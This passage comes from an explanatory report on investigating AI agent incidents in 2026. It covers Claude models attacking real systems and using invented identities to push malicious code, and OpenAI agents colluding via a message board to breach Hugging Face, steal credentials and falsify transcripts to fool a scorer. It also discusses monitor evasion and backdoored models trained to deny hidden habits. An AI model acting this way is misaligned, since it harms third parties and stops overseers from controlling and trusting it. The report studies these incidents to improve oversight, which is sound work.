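But the July report already contained facts that did not fit this verdict well. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year, correctly, as 2026.

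### The September verdict

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, reached a different conclusion. Anthropic now found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, by which Anthropic means a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

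Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. An investigator would not normally close a case because the administrator said she thought the databases were old copies. A chain of thought can also be slanted or incomplete, though it is more tempting to trust because the model writes it before acting and before anyone has accused it of anything.

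Anthropic's definition of "recklessness" is broader than the *Model Penal Code*'s because it includes agents that were never aware of the risk, which the Code would call negligent. To distinguish recklessness from negligence as the Code defines them, an investigator has to find out what the model could see when it acted, and most of Anthropic's tests are relevant to this.

### What Mythos 5 knew

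The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the signs of a real system. They showed separate copies of the model the results that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. For 72% of its actions it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it did not address whether the system was real.

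The gap is large, but bias may not explain all of it, because the researchers had asked the copies directly and the copies had not read the instructions that ruled out internet access. An employee who believes she is on a training server will also assume the customers' names are invented. It is harder to excuse Mythos 5 for never systematically testing whether the internet was real, and for not changing its mind as the evidence accumulated over more than a thousand actions. When outside security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

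Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% within roughly 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the package.

Some of that decline may have come from the agent's software, which twice compacted the transcript into a summary, as in the case of Summer Yue's inbox. Acknowledgment fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and rose back to about 40% after the second, which suggests that the answers depended partly on what happened to remain in the summaries.

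The share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not see. The answers were also inconsistent. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

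### What changed its behavior

The most informative tests used resampling: restarting a model from a point in a transcript, often with one thing changed, to see whether it acts differently. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the package plan and added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine security certificates. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of them.

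The best single piece of evidence against an honest mistake is that Mythos 5 doubted its belief and continued anyway. In one run it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". If a false belief had been driving the behavior, weakening the belief should have reduced the behavior. A person who deletes a database because she thinks it is a copy will usually stop when she begins to doubt that it is one.

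When the researchers inserted a stronger cue, a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. Somebody who wanted to hurt real companies would have had no reason to stop, so this result counts against malice about as strongly as the previous one counts against an honest mistake.

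In another test, a message reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one further turn of its own activity, in 45% after two and in 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent actions outweigh the instruction. The reminder was still in the text the model was working from, so failing to stop was not a simple lapse in James Reason's sense.

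Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, one such tool produced a sign that the model was representing the environment as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the results as weakly suggestive. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone in its reasoning.

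Together, the tests fit the Code's definition of recklessness better than the alternatives. Mythos 5 acknowledged the risk around the time it chose the plan, and more evidence of the risk made little difference to what it did. The evidence that it was aware of the risk is the weak point, because most of those acknowledgments were answers to questions that nobody asked during the incident, and being asked may have made it think of the risk.

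The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested, which was itself based on a Claude model and looked for sabotage and unusually reckless behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, but about half when the researchers removed it and left only the messages, commands and results.

### Opus 4.7 and the assumed permission

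Opus 4.7 made a different error. When the researchers asked during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. It had reasoned that the website must belong to the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. When the researchers then asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

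The resampling results suggest that the assumption really did guide its behavior:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system denying access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

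Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more proof of that did not change its behavior, but doubts about permission changed it a lot. Someone with a sincere but mistaken belief acts this way. Mythos 5 did almost the reverse, barely reacting when its stated belief was challenged.

The belief was still careless. Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of the reruns. A reasonable tester would have asked before downloading a real company's user list, so negligence fits well. Anthropic calls the behavior reckless, and one result supports this. When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, Opus 4.7 gave an average of 25% to the possibility that the target was a real company unconnected with the exercise. A person who saw a one-in-four chance of that and deleted an account anyway would be aware of a serious risk. But here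 too the researchers had raised the possibility, and the model had hardly ever done so unprompted.

### Two models that tried to stop

The internal research model tried hardest to find out whether the internet it was using was real. After losing its target, it wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while testing this, and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. The evidence was mixed. For example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed toward the real internet, while the original had judged that only 31% did. When the researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

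Much later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and ended the attack. In July Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring because the model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop on its own. But when the researchers restarted the model from that moment and followed it for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs.

Even with that figure, the model might have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, about 43% of runs would stop within a hundred actions. If the decisions were strongly linked, a run that ignored the company's name once might ignore it indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the one real run was a poor guide to how the model usually behaved.

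The research model had at least checked, so its false belief began as something close to a mistake, although a biased one. Continuing after a real company's name appeared, as most of the resampled runs did, was at least negligent. But the model doesn't seem to have been eager to go on. When the researchers let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

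In the actual incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task once it saw that its target was unreachable, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It then attacked someone else's machine, and later tried to abort seven more times. It never asked in its written reasoning whether it had authorization, and it raised the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1% of that reasoning. Negligence is the nearest term, and the people who built an exercise with no working exit deserve some of the blame. Anthropic has assessed this incident only briefly and is less worried about it than about the other three.

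### How much weight the tests can bear

Anthropic acknowledges several limits of these methods. Small changes in the wording of a question changed the models' answers. Edited transcripts and simulated tool results can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions. A restarted model may continue an attack partly because the transcript shows it already attacking. Other AI models graded most of the outputs, and the researchers could not check them all by hand. The researchers trust comparisons, such as the one between the 90% and the 40%, more than any single rate, and they sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

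The investigators were also examining their own employer's product. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The agreement, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend, gives METR access to transcripts and employees.

In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by a model to conceal its actions, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Most of the human saboteurs in the 2005 CERT study hid their identity or their actions, so the absence of concealment is some evidence against sabotage. It would be stronger evidence if the models had clearly understood that they were doing wrong, because an agent that believes it is in an exercise has no reason to hide what it does.

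In its September verdict, Anthropic still believed that none of the break-ins would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also traced part of the problem to one of its own decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that something was impossible. Its staff found the version trained without them more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now says that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 worse than later models.

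### The UK institute's incident

Another Mythos 5 incident, in late July, did involve deception. It happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of the model's 43 runs.

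AISI had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had not told them to leave third parties alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

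In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

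Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October assessment as calling this "a severe form of dishonesty". In a human insider, invented identities and doctored records would be strong evidence of malice. The deception shows that the agent was prepared to lie to the maintainer to get the code accepted, but it is weaker evidence that the agent knew he was real. The agent would have had the same reason to deceive him if it had thought he was a character in the exercise.

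In August, less than a week after Anthropic's first verdict, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested the question directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and gave it a summary of its earlier work, as the original software would have done. The original summary had misleadingly described real people with words such as "persona", so they made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Another program simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

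With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when the researchers asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 additions, it still attacked, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. A further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

This looks worse than Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped the original attack. One possible reason is where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while AISI put its additions in a long summary of past work. Mythos 5 had already obeyed recent reminders much more reliably than older ones. AISI notes that operators would usually put a rule about scope in the instructions, not in a summary.

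When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave unsound reasons for its answers. In about 90% of them, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes the point in question. In 12%, it again treated the year 2026 as suspicious.

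Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Their stronger argument is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so it can't simply have lacked the ability to reason well. They also point out that every invalid argument they recorded favored the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was real, so that was the only wrong conclusion available.

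The gap between what the model said and what it did is harder to interpret. If the Friday administrator had told a colleague that the databases were live and then deleted them, her statement would nearly prove that she knew. But a model that answers a question in one copy of a transcript and attacks in another may never have considered that question in the copy where it attacked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any written reasoning about real harm. Judging by the written reasoning, the other runs look more like negligence.

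### Whether the newer models are better

Both organizations also ran wider tests in simulated settings. Anthropic counted runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious file or deceiving a person. Järviniemi and colleagues counted runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery (AISI) |
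|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |

The two columns measure different things. Anthropic's test is designed to provoke bad behavior, so its rates are probably higher than they would be under ordinary conditions. Mythos 5 has the worst results in both columns, and the Claude models released after it do much better.

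XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or a greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has a fairly direct comparison for the effect of training. It gave one copy of Mythos 5 more exercises in respecting limits, starting from the same half-trained version as the released model. That copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

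According to AISI, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. It correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have held back if it had thought the targets were real.

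The models also differed in why they wrote that they had not attacked. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a more capable model with the same inclinations might have found a way around the obstacles.

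## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation and its falsified records

The incident that led Anthropic to search its own tests began with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an AI agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to capture a flag. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The company meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they all used the same store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

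*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had exposed online. The next day the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and they copied private data and source code until the company shut them out on July 13. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

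OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and obtained more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the written reasoning.

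OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their evidence dates from July 7 or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to examine, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation.

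The three investigators also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out resampling the model, the method that revealed most about Mythos 5. Wijk and colleagues could study what the agents had done and written, but could not test whether they would have acted differently in other circumstances.

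### Why the agents attacked

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness the agent has to use does not give access to the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have passed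 by submitting their flags.

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Interest the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How the scorer worked, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
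| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 is too small to establish the motive, especially since the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. When the classifier was limited to one main motive per agent, it selected the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

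OpenAI instead describes the motive as cheating by finding or stealing solutions. The agents' downloading of private files from a closely related benchmark supports this. But an agent could also study another agent's transcript for clues about scoring, and many of these agents already believed that their task had no solution. The account by Wijk and colleagues better explains why agents that could already produce the flag kept going.

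Forlini (2026) calls the attack an elaborate cover-up in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. That makes it sound as if the agents were hiding from OpenAI, but there is much less evidence for that.

### Whether they knew it was out of bounds

Several of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had written that the systems they attacked were simulated. The OpenAI agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were also attacking.

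Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that some agents knew but not what proportion did.

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another, which had access to an email account, asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. A different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, although it was itself probably taking part in the attack. Another realized that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's running machines and decided not to, but kept using stolen credentials.

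If employees had written these things, an investigator could easily show that they knew they were entering another company's systems without permission, which would make it a knowing violation. They would look reckless rather than malicious about any damage they caused, because they were not trying to hurt Hugging Face and some of them tried to avoid doing so.

Some agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, a possible excuse that an employee might also offer. They received requests and assignments through the board, and one OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. But an employee whose coworker asks for help breaking into another company would normally be expected to refuse, or at least to tell somebody.

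A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report, though they did not look for one.

### Rebuilding the record

The investigators' early evidence was incomplete. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much was missing, they took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

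For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for references to the main message board and supplied the almost 1,200 transcripts it found, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. Given the sample size, the true share of exact matches could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

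The test covers only agents that used the main board, so it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there. Most transcripts are also missing small parts, often because the agent's computer had reset, and some seem to end early.

None of the transcripts recorded when actions took place. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct this within the limits on time and computing power, so Wijk and colleagues estimated it. They looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for instance in a reply from a website, and spaced the steps between those points evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with three steps in between, the method puts those steps at 10:05, 10:10 and 10:15.

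They tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the truth, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so most of the tests were easy cases. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

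A difference of a few minutes can reverse the order of events, as with the warning email in the Friday case. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified records before another agent told the board how to do it. Those agents may have found the method on their own, or the estimated times may be wrong.

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught the model lying,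 but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

### The falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries in which agents deliberately falsified the record of an action or its result. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about. They learned of the falsification only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had failed to find it.

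All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and for transcripts with many false entries. They found neither, but a successful falsification might not be visible. Some agents also tried to remove earlier entries. The investigators found no case where this worked before July 13, but they cannot rule it out.

Wijk and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20. On July 13, agents had gained administrator access to the software that stored the board, and by July 19 they also had it for the cluster of machines running that software. By then, the agents could probably have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents changed much, partly because the agents had little reason to, but the researchers had no transcripts from around July 19 to check.

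OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified transcripts, particularly as Wijk and colleagues think a scorer checking for cheating would probably have used the same kind of transcript they had. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on some other record, and comparing that record with the 96 transcripts would then show what the agents had done. Neither report addresses the conflict, because the two came out on the same day and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

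### Hugging Face's own records

Records that the agents could not alter are useful because they can expose false entries in the records that the agents could alter. If Hugging Face logged a command at 16:07 and the agent's transcript shows it doing something harmless at that time, at least one of the records is wrong. The brokerage records in the Duronio case were useful for the same reason.

Hugging Face's records also helped identify the attacker. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. Each company had found the same traces without relying on the other's logs.

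The two sets of records also agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on July 13, and the transcripts show agents discovering that their credentials no longer worked. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent that found the exposed credentials had two working ones, but OpenAI puts the number at 14. Hugging Face's logs could show how many the agents used.

These records are not completely safe either. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so an investigator would trust logs more if the company had already sent them somewhere the agents could not reach. Forlini notes that the company's post-mortem, published on July 29, includes code and evidence from its systems. But even perfect logs from Hugging Face would show only what the agents did there, so an investigator still has to read the transcripts to learn why they did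 it.

### What the falsification shows

When a human insider falsifies a log, investigators usually take it as a sign that the person knew they had done wrong. But the OpenAI agents thought a scorer would read the record, so changing it might have been one more way to get a passing score.

The two explanations predict different behavior. An agent hiding from people should try to conceal the break-in and treat its written reasoning as a risk, since it had often described its plans openly there. An agent trying to pass the test should focus mostly on the entries that show how it got the flag.

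The evidence mostly fits the second description. Whenever the investigators saw an agent give a reason for altering its transcript, it mentioned the automated scorer, not humans. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought its appearance in the transcript would count against them. This precaution would not hide an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

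The untouched reasoning is weaker evidence than it appears, because an agent that believed nobody would see its reasoning had no need to alter it, whoever it was trying to deceive. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

Agents also showed some signs of concealing their actions from people. They gave malicious changes bland descriptions, and one chose a stolen account because it looked more established and was more likely to win approval. These deceptions helped the agents get into Hugging Face, so they are consistent with pursuing a score, but the people they were meant to deceive had no role in the scoring.

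A desire for a high score alone does not explain the agents' behavior either. Some agents risked crashing their own runs to test ways of falsifying records, then shared the results. They seem to have cared about other agents' scores as well as their own.

Even if the score was the agents' only motive, the false entries are good evidence that they knew they were breaking the rules of the test. The agents had been instructed to use only the intended weakness and told that other approaches would fail. An agent that wanted to make a forbidden method look like the permitted one knew the difference between them. An employee who fakes a safety inspection to earn a bonus likewise knows that the inspection was required, but may not want anyone to get hurt. The evidence that the agents knew the attack on Hugging Face was wrong comes from what they wrote about it.

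Nobody knows how far the agents would have taken this, because many of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once early on July 12. The investigators could not find out why they stopped. Most of these agents probably stopped before submitting an answer supported by a falsified record.

### How independent the inquiry was

*METR DFIR Role*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI defined the period, assembled the data and provided the desks. It could remove any non-public information from the text except the general scope and terms of the inquiry, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. It also supplied free access, worth about $400,000, to the model that read the data. The post compares this to air-crash investigators working at the airline's desk, from a flight recorder the airline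 selected, while the airline edits their report. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI can check the findings against the data.

The post is openly hostile and mocks a METR job advertisement line by line. But Wijk and colleagues disclose nearly all the facts the post relies on, and they concede part of its argument. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment while drafting and editing.

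They also have a reasonable defense. They took no payment apart from free use of the model. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, and they stand by those conclusions. When they complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They think the inquiry sets an excellent precedent.

Their findings are some evidence that OpenAI did not control the result. They published a motive that differs from the one OpenAI gave, and a count of falsified transcripts that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance about its logs. A company with full control would probably have removed at least the count. The blog post's claim that the report "went with the grain" is therefore too strong.

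The limits on scope did more damage, because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI reports that one of its monitoring tools raised an alert on June 27, and that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI now says some early signals could have led to a faster response. An outside investigator would want to know who saw the alert and what they understood at the time, but the agreement ruled out those questions.

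OpenAI is also the only source on how the behavior originated. It reports that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment, and that such behavior became more common as training went on. The admission is more believable because it is unflattering, but Wijk and colleagues had no opportunity to test it.

Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents and did not respond to a question about it. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt only in general terms. The exact wording would show whether anyone had told the agents to leave other companies' systems alone.

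## Which practices carry over to AI agents

No established method exists for investigating an AI agent, according to AI Investigations, a website for people who have to do it. The site describes research on human insiders, including CERT's case collection and Shaw and Sellers's critical path, as the closest model it has found, but says this research needs adapting. Some insider practices need very little adapting because they limit or record what an account does, whether a person or an AI agent is using it.

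### Controls on the account

Investigators need to know whose agent acted before they can learn much else, so each agent needs its own identity. In February 2026, a maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a personal attack. AI Investigations reports that nobody has reliably identified who was running the agent, and that people still dispute whether it acted on its own. A company can identify who is running its own agents because it issues their accounts. Each run also needs a separate identity, because several copies of one model may be working at once.

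Least privilege, giving an account only the access its job requires, also carries over. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its break-ins. But companies need to test the limits they set. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping a sandbox or gaining privileges nobody had given them.

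Prompt removal of access works on agents, but the order of steps matters. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as a last resort, because stopping an agent destroys evidence, whereas a dismissed employee still remembers what she was doing. The company also has to look for credentials the agent has picked up. OpenAI's agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, according to The Decoder, so a list of the accounts OpenAI had issued would not have been enough.

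A second approver for destructive actions is useful with AI agents, as with employees, because one confused or determined actor can't complete the action alone. In the UK institute's incident, the maintainer was in effect a second approver when he refused Mythos 5's malicious code despite pressure from several invented colleagues. Software can do some of the approving. Anthropic found that the filters in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents. Another copy of the same model is a poor approver because it may accept the same bad reasoning. One of Anthropic's own monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

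The case for logs that the actor cannot change grew stronger during 2026. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, first collected for a report covering February and March, includes no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs. By July, OpenAI's agents were falsifying their transcripts. In an October post summarized in its *Updates*, METR urges companies to treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses.

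### Baselines and precursors

An employee's habits usually change slowly, but an agent's can change overnight when the developer updates the model. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked several models to improve a company's funding pitch and gave them documents showing that the company's main client used the product to watch and target a population. Kimi K2.5 warned the investors in 65% of runs, and DeepSeek v3.2 never did. A company that replaced one model with the other would see its agent's behavior change sharply even though nothing had gone wrong.

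The investigator therefore needs a new baseline for each model version. Unlike with a new employee, the company can create one quickly by running the new version through a few hundred old jobs before it starts work.

CERT's model of sabotage begins with a grievance, but for an AI agent, earlier boundary-breaking is a more promising warning sign. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the two faults behind its models' break-ins. Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing in a business test after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

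Earlier signs of misconduct, such as cheating on tests, are too common in AI models to predict much on their own. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests of models, so flagging every model that has ever cheated would probably flag too many to be useful. Anthropic knew about its models' earlier conduct, but its pre-release tests did not indicate misalignment this severe.

### Interviewing a model

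AI Investigations advises responders not to ask an agent in the first hours why it did something, and to treat its later answers as "artifacts, not testimony". Questioning the original agent adds to the text it is working from, so it is safer to question a copy. The investigator can ask many copies the same question in different words, and should report how often each answer came up.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested 14 versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to have a secret habit, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny having it. The models admitted the habit in about 4%, 7% or 22% of their answers, depending on how strongly the wording of their standing instructions pushed them to disclose it.

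Even with the most effective instructions, about 78% of answers were denials or evasions. If a model without the habit almost never reports having it, one denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.78, which would lower a 50% suspicion only to 44%. Confessions are imperfect evidence too. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed an unmodified model to name its goal, it sometimes made one up, and the made-up goal matched one of the 14 habits in 9% of answers and another in 6.5%.

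The researchers then tried a kind of interview that has no human equivalent. They trained fresh copies of the original Llama model, called "students", on the secretive model's answers to ordinary chat questions. The students picked up the habit but less of the secrecy. Under the same three sets of instructions, their average confession rates peaked at 16%, 40% and 65% during training. Removing every answer that openly displayed the habit from the training data made no significant difference, so the students had apparently learned it from subtler patterns.

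The gains were much smaller when the student was a smaller Llama model. The secretive models had learned only to deny a habit, whereas a more capable model might work out when someone is auditing it. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model does this reliably, so nobody can yet check whether the method would work on one that does.

### The substitution test with other models

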